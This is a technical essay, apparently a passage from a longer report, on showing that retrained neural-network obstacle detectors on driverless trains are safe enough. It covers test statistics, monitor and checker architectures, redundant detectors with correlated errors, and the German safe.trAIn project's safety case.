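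If a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, 300 million hours contain 30,000 encounters, the same number as in the first calculation. The track is empty for almost all of that time. Staging the encounters on a test line avoids the wait, but the supplier must then measure separately how often trains meet obstacles and show that the actors and dummies resemble real obstacles.

Hours in service also count as failure-free only if someone would have noticed a failure. If the model fails to detect a person on the track and the person steps off in time, there is no accident to record. Salako and Muhammad found that even an assessor who uses logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions if the logs have too little detail. For example, an entry marked only "wrong" does not show whether the system missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They also recommend logging the software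 version with each decision. Otherwise, a railway could not tell which model was running during which hours.

### The limits of testing

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in the early 1990s that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing, because the failure rates involved are so low that the tests would take far too long. They also argued that models that extrapolate from the faults found during debugging did not help. Running several independently written programs side by side did not help either, they argued, because showing that the programs fail independently would also take impractically long.

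Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different route. If an assessor has no strong beliefs beforehand and sees no failure for a time t₀, the chance of no failure during a further time t is about

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for three months without a failure therefore has only an even chance of running for three more without one. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as a good development process and experience with similar products, and doubted that it could make up a difference of several powers of ten.

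*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 for validating the software aspects of system safety, though the standard also recognises that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

The argument applies to extreme targets, and testing is still useful for modest ones. The software-based protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, according to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. By the first formula, that target requires 3,000 failure-free demands, which is practical to test. A railway supplier can likewise test a perception model against a modest miss rate if other parts of the system provide the rest of the required safety.

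### What the old model's record is worth

After each retraining, the supplier would like to count some of the old model's successes towards the new one, and Bayesian inference offers a way to do this. Before the tests, the assessor expresses their beliefs about p, the probability of a miss per encounter, as a probability distribution called the prior. Each encounter without a miss multiplies the weight of every value of p by 1 − p, so high values gradually become less probable.

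An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) credits to work by Bishop, Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and others, needs only one or two statements that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that p is below one in 10,000". The result is then the most pessimistic one that any prior consistent with those statements would give.

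Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, extended the method to a new system that replaces an old one. If the old system fails with known probability p_A, and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse, the expected failure probability of the new one before any tests is at most

1 − (1 − p_A)·c.

With p_A at one in 10,000 and c at 90 per cent, the upper bound on the expected miss probability is about 10 per cent. The old model's excellent record hardly matters, because if the new model is worse, in the worst case it misses every time. Tests soon rule that out, and after 3,000 encounters without a miss the bound falls to about 1.1 in 10,000. But the guaranteed confidence that the new model is no worse than the old one stays at 90 per cent however many such tests follow, because a model that is only slightly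 worse would pass them almost as easily.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using what is known about the old system as the prior for the new one, even if the new one is certainly better. Suppose the old model misses either one obstacle in 10,000 or one in two, and nobody knows which. A few hundred detections without a miss would rule out the second rate. But if the old model does miss one in two, an improved model might miss one in 1,000 and could easily pass the same tests. An assessor using the old prior would then wrongly conclude that the new model misses only one in 10,000.

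*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) generalises the approach to other claims of improvement, including "proven in use". *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which an assessor wants to use a self-driving car's winter record in a city to support the claim that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 scenarios in summer. For each season, the assessor is 80 per cent confident beforehand that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. The assessor is also 90 per cent confident that the rate is no worse in summer than in winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving.

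After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the guaranteed confidence in the claim is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9 per cent. Those winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer scenarios, and the benefit levels off as more winter scenarios are added.

The whole gain depends on the assessor's 90 per cent confidence that the new situation is no worse. Here the software stays the same and weather statistics support the judgement. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. A retrained model has no equivalent of the weather statistics. If only the random seed has changed, the new model is about as likely to be worse than the old one as better, so the confidence should be near 50 per cent. Comparing the two models on test scenes can raise it. In the earlier example with 50 fixes and 40 regressions, the chance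 that the new model is really better is about 85 per cent. But the supplier cannot also count the scenes used in that comparison as fresh evidence for the new model.

Some uses of the method gain a lot from the possibility that the software has no faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this idea to aircraft. An aircraft type may make 100 million or more flights over its life, but flight tests might provide only about 1,000. Combined with some confidence that the software is fault-free, those tests can still justify operating a small fleet for the first six months. If there are no failures, that record can then justify operating a larger fleet for the next six months, and so on. A railway could introduce a perception model in the same gradual way, but few assessors would give much weight to the possibility that an image network never misses anything.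 Each retraining also interrupts the sequence, because the next period begins with a model that has no service record.

### Using the same test set again

One computer processing ten images a second can rerun a stored test of 30,000 encounters, each with 100 images, in about three and a half days. Collecting and labelling the encounters is the expensive part, so suppliers have good reason to keep a test set for years.

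A test set becomes less valuable as engineers use it. They look at the misses, collect similar images and retrain. The next model does better on those scenes, partly because the engineers used the test to choose its training images. Using the test to choose between candidate models has a similar effect, even if nobody looks at the images. If 20 models each miss 1 per cent of obstacles and their errors are unrelated, each will miss about ten on average in a test with 1,000 obstacles, but the best of them will typically miss only four or five by chance. A supplier that releases that model and reports its score will understate the miss rate by about half. The bias is smaller for models trained on much the same data, because they share many errors.

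*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* describes a procedure in which testers draw images at random from a database. If too many of the images do not fit what the network has learned, developers retrain it with more images and the testers repeat their runs. If the extra training images come from the same database, the repeated runs partly test whether the network remembers images it was trained on.

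Even with fresh encounters each time, repeated testing lets bad releases through. A test at 95 per cent confidence gives a model exactly at the limit a 5 per cent chance of passing. If a supplier submits 20 such models over the years and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, the supplier could allow each release a risk of 0.25 per cent. The factor of 3 in the formula then becomes about 6, and each release needs 60,000 encounters without a miss instead of 30,000. The same arithmetic applies to failed candidates that are never released. After 14 attempts with a 5 per cent risk each, the chance that an unacceptable model has passed at least once is about even. An assessor therefore needs to know how many models the supplier tested before the one in the safety case.

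With a reused test set the results are not independent, and every release with a weakness that the set cannot reveal will pass.

A supplier can slow the decline by letting the assessor hold the test set and report only pass or fail. The supplier also has to replace old encounters, mostly with staged ones, because so few occur in normal service.

### Simulation

Simulated scenes come with exact labels and can show a child on the track in a snowstorm without endangering anyone. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* draws its test cases at random from a statistical model of the conditions in which a system works, and recommends adding simulations because labelled data take a long time to obtain. Testers can also make rare conditions more common in simulation, and so learn far more about them from the same number of tests. If fog accounts for 1 per cent of real encounters but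 50 per cent of simulated ones, testers count each miss in fog as one fiftieth of a miss when they calculate the overall miss rate.

Simulation alone does not prove that the model responds to a rendered person as it would to a real one. If the real miss rate could be higher than the simulated rate, the supplier has to add the possible difference to its bound. Without other evidence, showing that this difference is below one in 10,000 takes about as many real encounters as the simulation was meant to replace. A difference measured before retraining may also not hold afterwards, because the retrained network may react differently to artificial textures. Simulation is therefore better for finding weaknesses than for proving a low miss rate.

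### Scenario classes

Testers can also divide encounters into classes, such as adults in daylight or animals at night, and test each one separately. If class i makes up a share wᵢ of real encounters and the model misses a proportion pᵢ of them, the overall miss rate is

p = Σ wᵢ pᵢ.

A rare class then needs fewer tests. If people in wheelchairs account for one encounter in 1,000, then 300 staged encounters without a miss bound their miss rate at 1 per cent, which adds at most one in 100,000 to the overall rate. A random sample of 30,000 encounters would include only about 30 such people. But a 1 per cent miss rate is poor protection for people in wheelchairs, so the supplier should set a limit for each class as well as for the total.

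The calculation assumes that the shares are right, that no class is missing and that the tests within a class represent it. The last assumption is doubtful for a neural network, as the earlier example of two similar vehicles on a level crossing shows.

### Classes taken from the network itself

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for obstacle detection on driverless freight trains. The test derives the classes from the trained network. The paper accepts a miss rate of 4 per cent for one network because its design combines several independent detectors.

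They first calculate that a supplier using plain random sampling needs 367,702 images to estimate a miss rate near 4 per cent to within 0.1 percentage points at 99.9 per cent confidence. The number is so large mainly because the margin is narrow. A supplier whose network has a true miss rate of 2 per cent could show with the same confidence that the rate is below 4 per cent using one or two thousand independent images.

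Peleska and colleagues raise the more basic objection to plain sampling that the test images may not be independent. They call this "the crucial problem", because a network may not distinguish between scenes as people do. Testers who choose images of a cow, a car and a fallen tree may still be testing the same parts of the network each time.

Their alternative analyses the network layer by layer. Two images belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other without altering the network's output on the way. Testers then draw random images in batches, each large enough to reach every known class at least once. The batch size follows from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set. If an image falls into class i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of images is

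E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − Π(1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx.

The example assumes ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, so there are 330 error classes, each containing about 0.012 per cent of all images. The formula gives a batch size of 52,617 images, but random batches sometimes need more, and 90,000 always sufficed in the experiments. Five such batches contain 450,000 images. For a measured miss rate of 2 per cent, the upper limit at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 2.1 per cent.

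Peleska and colleagues also estimate the risk that testing has missed an error class. In their simulation, all five batches included a class that made up one in 10,000 images. No batch missed a class until its share fell to one in 100,000, when one of the five did. They take one in 100,000 as the limit for the share of an undiscovered class. The formula 3/n gives a similar figure, one in 150,000, for 450,000 images.

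This describes what the tests have covered better than plain sampling does, but the class figures are invented. In 2023 there was no public data set of real obstacles on railways, and Peleska and colleagues left the trial on a trained network to later work. The method still relies on randomly chosen images that represent the line. After retraining, the network has new classes, so the supplier must repeat the analysis and run all the images again. Peleska and colleagues expect suppliers to rely heavily on altered copies of existing images to reach the required numbers. Ten altered copies of one photograph are not ten independent encounters, so the supplier would have to show how many independent encounters they should count as.

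## Can safety rest on something other than the model?

If a supplier cannot show by testing that each retrained model rarely misses an obstacle, it can try to keep the train safe even when the model is wrong. It assigns the safety requirement to a conventional component, such as a checker that must approve every decision to keep moving, and does not change that component when it retrains the model. A worse model would then cause more needless stops but no more collisions.

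### Safety bags and certificates

EN 50716 recommends one such technique, the safety bag, at SIL 1 to SIL 4. A safety bag is a monitor that runs on its own computer and follows a different specification from the main system. It has to keep the main computer's actions safe, but it doesn't have to ensure they are correct. None of the approved combinations of techniques includes a safety bag, so a supplier that uses one must still justify the rest of its architecture to the assessor.

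A safety bag for speed is simple because it only compares the measured speed with a limit. A safety bag for obstacles has to determine whether the track is free, which is the task the supplier needed a network for.

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) analyse this problem for self-driving cars in *Certified Control*. A monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent accidents in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a monitor with its own simplified perception cannot meet all three requirements. Suppose the monitor brakes when a lidar (laser scanner) detects enough points close to the car. A threshold high enough to ignore falling snow may also ignore a motorcycle, while a lower one makes the car brake for snow. Software that can tell snow from motorcycles would be hard to verify.

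Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so in their solution the main system selects sensor readings as evidence that the way is clear, and the monitor checks this evidence, called a certificate. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the main system can leave readings out but cannot invent any. In the lidar version, the main system removes the snow points and passes on the rest. The monitor checks that every remaining point lies beyond the stopping distance and that the points cover the lane without large gaps. A laser beam that comes back from beyond the stopping distance has hit nothing on the way, so a closer obstacle that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps would leave too large a gap.

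Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow. They also altered the main system so that it wrongly deleted the points on plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The monitor detected the gap and rejected the certificate. A retrained network that deleted too many points would fail in the same harmless way. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the main system, and the researchers verified it with a hand-written proof.

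### CLEARSY's track checker

The French company CLEARSY applied this idea to trains in a study for the International Union of Railways (UIC). Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describes the design. A network receives the picture from one camera and proposes the path of the track ahead. A safety controller, written as conventional software, then does three things:

1. It searches the picture from a second camera for the edges of rails, but only along the proposed lines.
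2. It checks that the lines could be two parallel rails 1,435 mm apart, with plausible curves and slopes.
3. It calculates the distance to the end of the path and reports this as free track, or reports zero if a check fails.

The safety claim is that the reported distance is always shorter than the length of free track. Henon divides it into smaller claims: a path that passes the checks is free, the distance formulas are correct, the code implements them correctly, and the computer runs the code reliably. None of these claims is about the network, so safety "relies solely on the controller", according to CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026).

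CLEARSY trained the network on only 650 images from a train simulation game, and it was about 90 per cent accurate. If the claim holds, its errors cause delays but do not endanger anyone. The system is a proof of concept and measures distance poorly because its cameras have no zoom. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes the controller's development with the B method, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. The paper leaves full certification to later work.

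### A person between the rails

A proof that the code meets its specification does not help if the specification is wrong. Henon's central premise is that only a free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart. If the network misses a car or a fallen tree and proposes a path straight through it, the obstacle hides the rails, so the controller finds no edges there and shortens the free distance. But a person standing midway between the rails may hide neither of them, and the controller may then leave the free distance unchanged.

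Let the camera be at height h above the middle of a straight, level track with gauge g. Where the person stands, the lines of sight to the two rails form a triangle that narrows towards the top. At height z, its half-width is

(g/2) · (1 − z/h).

For a camera 2.5 metres above the rails, this is about 32 cm at a height of 1.4 metres, roughly adult shoulder height, and 22 cm at 1.75 metres. An adult's shoulders extend about 25 cm from the middle of the body, and the head much less. The picture would therefore show two unbroken rails with the person between them, however far away the person stood, and a child would have even more room.

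The same rules would approve a track with a rock between the rails or someone standing just beside it. The controller might also approve a neighbouring track, because it has the right gauge, while a car stood on the train's own track. Henon mentions that multiple tracks need extra attention. The controller would need a map and the position of the points to know which track the train will take.

None of the checks Henon lists covers the space between, above and beside the rails, so the controller would have to sense that space itself. It could use the lidar rule of Jackson and colleagues, but that rule can miss a tall, very thin object. The rule also leads to needless stops because it cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The gaps between laser beams also grow with distance. The table assumes beams 0.1 degrees apart, a two-second reaction time and braking at 1 metre per second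 squared.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Gap between beams at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 84 m | 15 cm |
| 60 km/h | 172 m | 30 cm |
| 120 km/h | 622 m | 1.1 m |

At 120 km/h, a person could stand between two neighbouring beams.

A checker can even make a train less safe if it can overrule warnings. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues simulated a shunting train that used a real neural network to detect signals. One safeguard stopped the train if the network found no signal where the map showed one. With this safeguard alone, 82.8 per cent of 500 runs were safe. When they added a checker that could reject the network's detections, the share fell to 63.0 per cent. The checker rejected every false detection, but also many correct ones, including stop signals. When it could no longer reject stop signals, the share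 rose to 80.4 per cent. A checker for obstacles should therefore be able to withdraw permission to move, but never to cancel a warning.

### Six detectors on a freight train

A supplier can combine several detectors that are unlikely to miss the same obstacle, instead of checking one model. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculate whether this would be safe enough for driverless freight trains at up to 120 km/h. They chose that limit because nobody had published reliable failure rates for camera-based detection at higher speeds.

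Their basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor board and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing. If either reports an obstacle, so does the module. The train carries three such modules, with differently trained networks and different conventional software, and brakes as soon as the three disagree. The analysis has five steps:

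1. A fault tree sets out which combinations of faults would make a module report free track when there is an obstacle.
2. Tests on random images estimate how often each channel misses an obstacle.
3. A statistical test checks whether the two channels are independent.
4. A Markov model, which follows a module through its processing stages with a probability for each fault, gives the chance that the module misses an obstacle.
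5. A final calculation combines the three modules.

The example assumes that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. A module then misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them. With an obstacle or a degraded image twice a day, the three modules together fail dangerously at a rate of

(2/24) · 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

Gleirscher and colleagues justify a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, at the edge of SIL 3, by the small number of people at risk in a freight train collision. A single module would fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, far above the target. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its own factors. They conclude that three independent two-channel modules would be safe enough even with cameras alone, though a supplier would need UL 4600 as well as the railway standards to certify them.

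On these figures, retraining could make the networks much worse before the combined miss rate exceeded the target. If the conventional channels still miss 4 per cent of obstacles, each network could miss up to about 27 per cent. A supplier could rule out a miss rate that high by testing the network on a few dozen independent encounters.

The drawback of this design is more false alarms, because any one of the six channels can stop the train. If each channel raises a false alarm once every 1,000 hours, and no two do so at the same time, a train that runs 5,000 hours a year will stop needlessly 30 times.

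### Do the detectors fail together?

All of this arithmetic depends on independence, which CENELEC itself is sceptical about. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, EN 50716 highly recommends diverse programming, in which several teams implement the same specification. But its description of the technique (D.16) says that diverse versions "too often fail on the same inputs", even when they use different algorithms, and that no effective method exists for assessing how diverse they are.

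Neural networks have the same problem. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of image classifiers with separate data, network structures and training runs. The correlation between their errors was still close to 0.60. If two channels each miss a share p of obstacles and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss

p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

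With p at 4 per cent and ρ at 0.60, two channels together miss about one obstacle in 40. If their errors were independent, they would miss one in 625. Gottschalk and colleagues used small academic data sets, and a network may share fewer errors with conventional image processing than with another network. But the three networks in the freight train design are exposed to correlated errors. In the experiments, forcing networks to make different errors lowered the correlation but also made each network worse. Giving them simulated views from different sensors worked better, though the errors were still not independent.

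Retraining may not remove the shared errors either. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) trained ten kinds of network to classify pixels in hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light. In one set of training runs, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels. When the researchers repeated the training with four other random seeds, all ten still got 1,156 of those pixels wrong every time. The images are unrelated to railways, but the results show that some inputs can be hard for every network trained on the same data. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) found that networks that rely on many of the same image features tend to make the same mistakes, but that sharing few features does not guarantee different mistakes.

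On a railway, such an input might be a person in a grey coat in light fog. With two encounters a day, the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle at most once in about 830,000 encounters. Showing this directly would take about 2.5 million independent encounters without a joint miss. A small miss rate in each channel reduces that number only if the supplier can prove that the channels' misses are independent.

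The test in step three does not prove that the channels fail independently. Gleirscher and colleagues identify the pixels that each channel needs for its answer and check whether the two sets are statistically related. Two channels could use different parts of a picture and still both miss the person in grey. Counting joint misses would be a more relevant test, but it would need a great many images because such misses should be rare.

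Retraining can create new dependence between the networks' errors. Suppose all three networks miss rails under wet leaves, and the supplier retrains them on the same few thousand autumn images. If the labelling firm did not label people partly hidden by leaves, all three networks could learn to miss them. The supplier could instead retrain only one network per release and use separate images and labellers for each. Two of the three networks would then always be versions already used in service, but a correction would take three releases to reach every network.

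### Radar, lower speed, fences and remote staff

A sensor that needs no training removes one source of shared errors. For Ecotrain, a light rail shuttle, CLEARSY (2026) designed a radar system that scans a section of track and compares the result with a reference image of the empty track. It then reports to approaching trains whether the section is free, early enough for them to slow down. Retraining a train's camera model would not affect the radar. But the railway has to install and maintain equipment for every section it wants to protect, so radar makes more sense at level crossings than along a whole line. Someone also has to update the reference image when the track changes.

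Lower speed makes detection easier but lengthens the journey. On a 25 km branch line, a round trip without stops takes 50 minutes at 60 km/h and 75 minutes at 40 km/h. At the lower speed, an hourly service would need two trains instead of one.

A railway can also run driverless trains only on lines where obstacles are rare, or use fences and bridges to make obstacles rarer. The requirement for independence is then much easier to meet. If an obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours instead of twice a day, the six channels can be allowed to jointly miss one in 1,000. About 3,000 staged encounters without a joint miss would support that rate. But the railway has to pay for the fences and bridges, or do without driverless trains on its other lines. Fences also don't prevent degraded images, which the freight train assessment counts among its two daily events.

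Remote operators can deal with needless stops. If each of 100 trains stops 30 times a year, operators have about eight stops a day to examine, which takes 80 minutes at ten minutes each. Watching the track continuously would take far more people and lose much of the saving from removing drivers. An operator who releases a stopped train also overrules the checker, so a hurried mistake could send the train into a real obstacle. A safety-related application condition could limit the train to walking pace until it has passed the spot.

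### What retraining can leave unchanged

For a system with a checker, let r be the rate at which the model proposes to drive towards an obstacle, and u the share of those proposals that the checker approves. The rate of dangerous failures is then

r · u.

If the supplier can prove that u is zero for every output the model could produce, new weights do not affect the safety claim. The proof must not assume anything about the model. The checker also needs its own sensors or signed readings, and the model must have no way to move the train without the checker's approval.

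If u is small but not zero, safety still depends on the model. Suppose trains meet an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, the model misses one in 1,000, and the checker approves 1 per cent of the resulting proposals. The dangerous failure rate is then 10⁻⁹ per hour. A retrained model that misses one obstacle in 100 raises it to 10⁻⁸. Retraining can also change u, because the new model may make different mistakes, such as proposing more paths through people standing between the rails. Training the model to produce proposals that the checker approves is especially risky, since it could favour errors that the checker cannot detect.

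The supplier must also show that the model cannot disturb the checker. Under clause 7.3.4.9 of EN 50716, software components with different integrity levels must all meet the highest level unless there is evidence that the less critical components do not interfere with the more critical ones. If the model and the checker share a processor, a larger network could leave the checker too little time to run. Running them on separate computers therefore makes this evidence much easier to provide and to keep valid after retraining.

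With that evidence and a u of zero, the supplier could argue that the network needs only Basic Integrity, and so avoid both the written rationale for machine learning and the software assessment. The checker would keep its full integrity level and its existing evidence. Each new model would still need an impact analysis and the tests its integrity level requires. This argument would not work for the networks on the freight train, because the calculated failure rate depends on them. After retraining one of them, the supplier would have to measure its miss rate, repeat the independence test and recalculate the failure rate, but could keep the evidence for the conventional channels.

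In either design, the supplier has to recheck the interface and the timing. EN 50716 requires interface descriptions to cover every value the data type permits, including those the software does not use. If the supplier has tested the checker with all of these values, an odd output from a new model should do no harm. A new model might also take 0.3 seconds per image instead of 0.1. At 60 km/h, the train would then travel another 3.3 metres before the path arrived, and the checker would have to allow for this or reject the path as too old.

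The rate of needless stops will probably change with every retraining, but the supplier can measure it quickly, unlike a very low miss rate. A hundred trains run about 9,600 hours a week. If the new model runs on them in shadow mode and would cause one needless stop every 1,000 hours, the supplier will see about ten in the first week.

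## How can the safety case keep up with retraining?

Each new model produces new test results, and the supplier has to work them into the safety case before an assessor can judge the release. The German research project safe.trAIn tried to make this routine. From January 2022 to March 2025, a consortium of 16 companies, institutes and standards bodies led by Siemens developed an obstacle detector for a driverless regional train, an example safety case and a process for updating both. The consortium aimed for a prototype and a sound method and never intended to complete the safety case, as Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß explain in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report.

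### The detector and its target

The detector had to find people on the track and objects heavy enough to endanger passengers, such as trees, cars or landslides. The design in *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) uses data from cameras, lidar and satellite positioning. One component finds the train's own track, and learned detectors and a conventional one look for obstacles. A fusion stage combines their outputs, and monitors check the components during operation.

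Siemens Mobility's analysis found that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. The project therefore set its target per obstacle instead of per hour, allowing the system to miss at most 1 per cent:

probability of failure on demand = 1 − recall,

where recall is the share of obstacles that the system detects. Meller and colleagues equate this target with SIL 2. In the hourly table of EN 50129, the level depends on how rare obstacles are. At one obstacle in 10,000 hours, a 1 per cent miss rate gives 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, which is just inside SIL 1. To reach SIL 2, the supplier would have to show that obstacles are rarer or that some collisions harm nobody.

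A target of 1 per cent is far easier to test than the target of one in 10,000 considered earlier. About 300 independent encounters without a miss are enough to support the 1 per cent target, and a supplier could stage that many for every release.

### An argument built on known weaknesses

Engineers cannot trace a model's weights to requirements, so the project started from the known weaknesses of learned systems. Its method, set out in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, requires evidence that each one is under control. The list for the regional train has 22 entries, including poor labels, too few images of some conditions, and performance that declines as the surroundings change.

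To address inaccurate labels, for example, the team first breaks the concern down into goals for this particular train. For each goal, it writes a checkable requirement, usually with a threshold, such as a maximum share of wrong labels. It then chooses measures that produce the evidence. Siemens combined manual inspection of the labels with automatic checks, and studied how labelling errors affected the model.

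Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* says the institute led the work of arranging this evidence in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram with the main safety claim at the top, the supporting claims below it and the evidence at the bottom. The argument draws on five kinds of support, which Zeller calls pillars: the development process, redundancy among the detectors, an understanding of why the system gives its answers, tests, and monitoring in service. Strength in one pillar is meant to make up for weakness in another.

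Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) acknowledge in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that a list of known weaknesses may be incomplete, and they advise adding concerns specific to the application. They also point to a safety case for a car's pedestrian detector that followed a different method. Its argument was huge even for a very restricted operational domain, and nobody could tell whether it was complete. A supplier that retrains often would have to maintain an argument of that size.

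### Evidence on data, robustness, uncertainty and explanation

Weiß, Drabek and colleagues report in *safe.trAIn* that the project used public railway images and recordings from a test site of the freight company HVLE. Its partners implemented 20 measures of data quality, performance, robustness and explainability. One data check compares scenes in pairs. If two scenes are almost identical but have different labels, one label may be wrong. Another draws histograms that show where small changes in the input lead to large changes in the label, and an expert has to interpret the histograms.

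For robustness, the developers disturbed the input and measured the effect on the output. To explain the track detector's answers, they used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influenced an answer most. They kept the pixels above a threshold and compared that area A with the labelled track B:

overlap = area of (A and B) / area of (A or B).

Suppose the map marks 10,000 pixels, and 6,000 of them lie on a track that covers 14,000. The marked area and the track together cover 18,000 pixels, so the overlap is 6,000/18,000, or one third. A different threshold would give a different figure, and no rule determines how much overlap is enough.

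Another test measured how strongly human concepts, represented by sets of example pictures, affected the network's "obstacle" class. The concepts "vehicle on the rails" and "person on the rails" had identical scores. Zeller infers that the class depends on a context they share. That context might be the rails, in which case the score is weak evidence that the network recognises people. A supplier would have to repeat both tests after retraining because the results depend on the internal workings of the particular network tested.

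Fraunhofer IKS also developed PROWL, a monitor that compares its input with typical features of the objects in the operational domain and flags anything that does not match. It correctly flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box that the developers had left out of the domain. PROWL takes its features from a separate, general-purpose network, so retraining the obstacle detector would not change PROWL.

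Zeller and Schnitzer name methods for 17 of the 22 concerns. They set aside one more, a change in what counts as an obstacle, because a human "will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train". The project could not show that it had the remaining four under control:

- the difference between simulated and real images;
- unreliable answers in rare situations;
- uncertainty in the model's answers;
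- changes in operating conditions over time.

The fusion stage partly accounted for each detector's uncertainty, but the project did not investigate whether this was enough. All four gaps matter for retraining. Suppliers will probably retrain because of rare situations and changing conditions, and they will need simulated images to test the result.

### The assessors' review

Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, reports for TÜV Rheinland, a consortium member, that the detector did not yet perform well enough for its intended use. *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, from fellow member TÜV NORD, adds that the detector's range fell short of the required 600 metres. A train travelling at just under 120 km/h needs that distance to stop, given the braking rate and reaction time used earlier.

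Röhrig found the safety case unconvincing in several places. The project had not adequately justified its acceptance criteria and thresholds, and the value of its saliency maps depended heavily on who interpreted them. Röhrig also doubted that the tests were numerous and representative enough. Nobody had examined whether the training tools were fit for safety work, although TÜV NORD considers tools much more important here than in conventional development. Röhrig could not tell whether combining the detectors improved the overall result, and states that the project considered dissimilar processing paths but did not implement them. Siemens presents such paths as a principle of the architecture, so they may have been planned but mostly not built.

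TÜV Rheinland had led the work on requirements for the safety case and contributed to the architecture, so the assessment was a rehearsal and not independent, which makes the criticism more credible than the praise. Both organisations still call the method promising and want it applied more thoroughly. They also expect assessors of learned systems to rely less on checking conformity with rules and more on expert judgement of each case.

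The project added a section to the technical safety report, numbered 2½ because it follows the demonstration of correct operation. It covers uncertainty about the system's behaviour, especially any dangerous errors that testers found but developers could not correct. Röhrig explains that developers often cannot change one behaviour of a network without unwanted side effects. This section would be the natural place for a list of regressions. With each release, the supplier would remove the errors that retraining had corrected and add the new ones, so the assessor could see what had got worse in exchange for the improvement.

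### How good is good enough?

Röhrig's doubts about thresholds are part of a wider dispute. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reviews the three ways EU rules let a supplier show that a risk is acceptable. The supplier can follow an accepted code of practice, but none exists for safety-critical machine learning. It can estimate the risk explicitly, and such estimates have led to requirements from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. Or it can compare the system with a similar one already in use. Driverless metros run on closed tracks, so the remaining comparison is with a human driver.

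Experts disagree about how well drivers perform. Simply assuming one human error in 1,000 hours leads to comparatively strict requirements for the detector. But Thomas and Conrad cite an accident analysis that found drivers can avoid only 30 per cent of collisions, even in good visibility, because they rarely have time to see the obstacle and react. A detector held to that standard could fail to prevent 70 per cent of collisions, which the authorities and the public would have to accept. Thomas and Conrad want better data first.

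Thomas and Conrad list the 1 per cent target as an explicit risk estimate, whereas Zeller presents it as a comparison with the driver. The choice of justification affects how much testing every release needs, because a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many test encounters.

To connect requirements to a network whose workings nobody can interpret, Thomas and Conrad favour dividing the operational domain into many small parts, such as "adult standing, dusk, light rain, curved track". Each part gets its own requirement, training images and tests. They expect this to bring a learned component to about Basic Integrity, or possibly an initial safety integrity level, with the architecture providing the rest of the required integrity.

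After retraining, the division and its requirements would remain valid, and the tests would show where the new model had become worse. But the number of parts grows quickly. Five kinds of light, five of weather, four of track, five of obstacle and four distances make 2,000 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent in each would take 600,000 encounters. A supplier could afford that many only in simulation, and the difference between simulation and reality remains unresolved.

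### From a strange scene to a new release

*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* sets out how a model would go through development, testing and assessment again. When the trigger is a scene that the train does not recognise, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The train enters a safe state, for example by stopping, and records the scene for the developers.
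2. Engineers check whether the operational domain covers such scenes. If they extend it, they also revise the hazard analysis.
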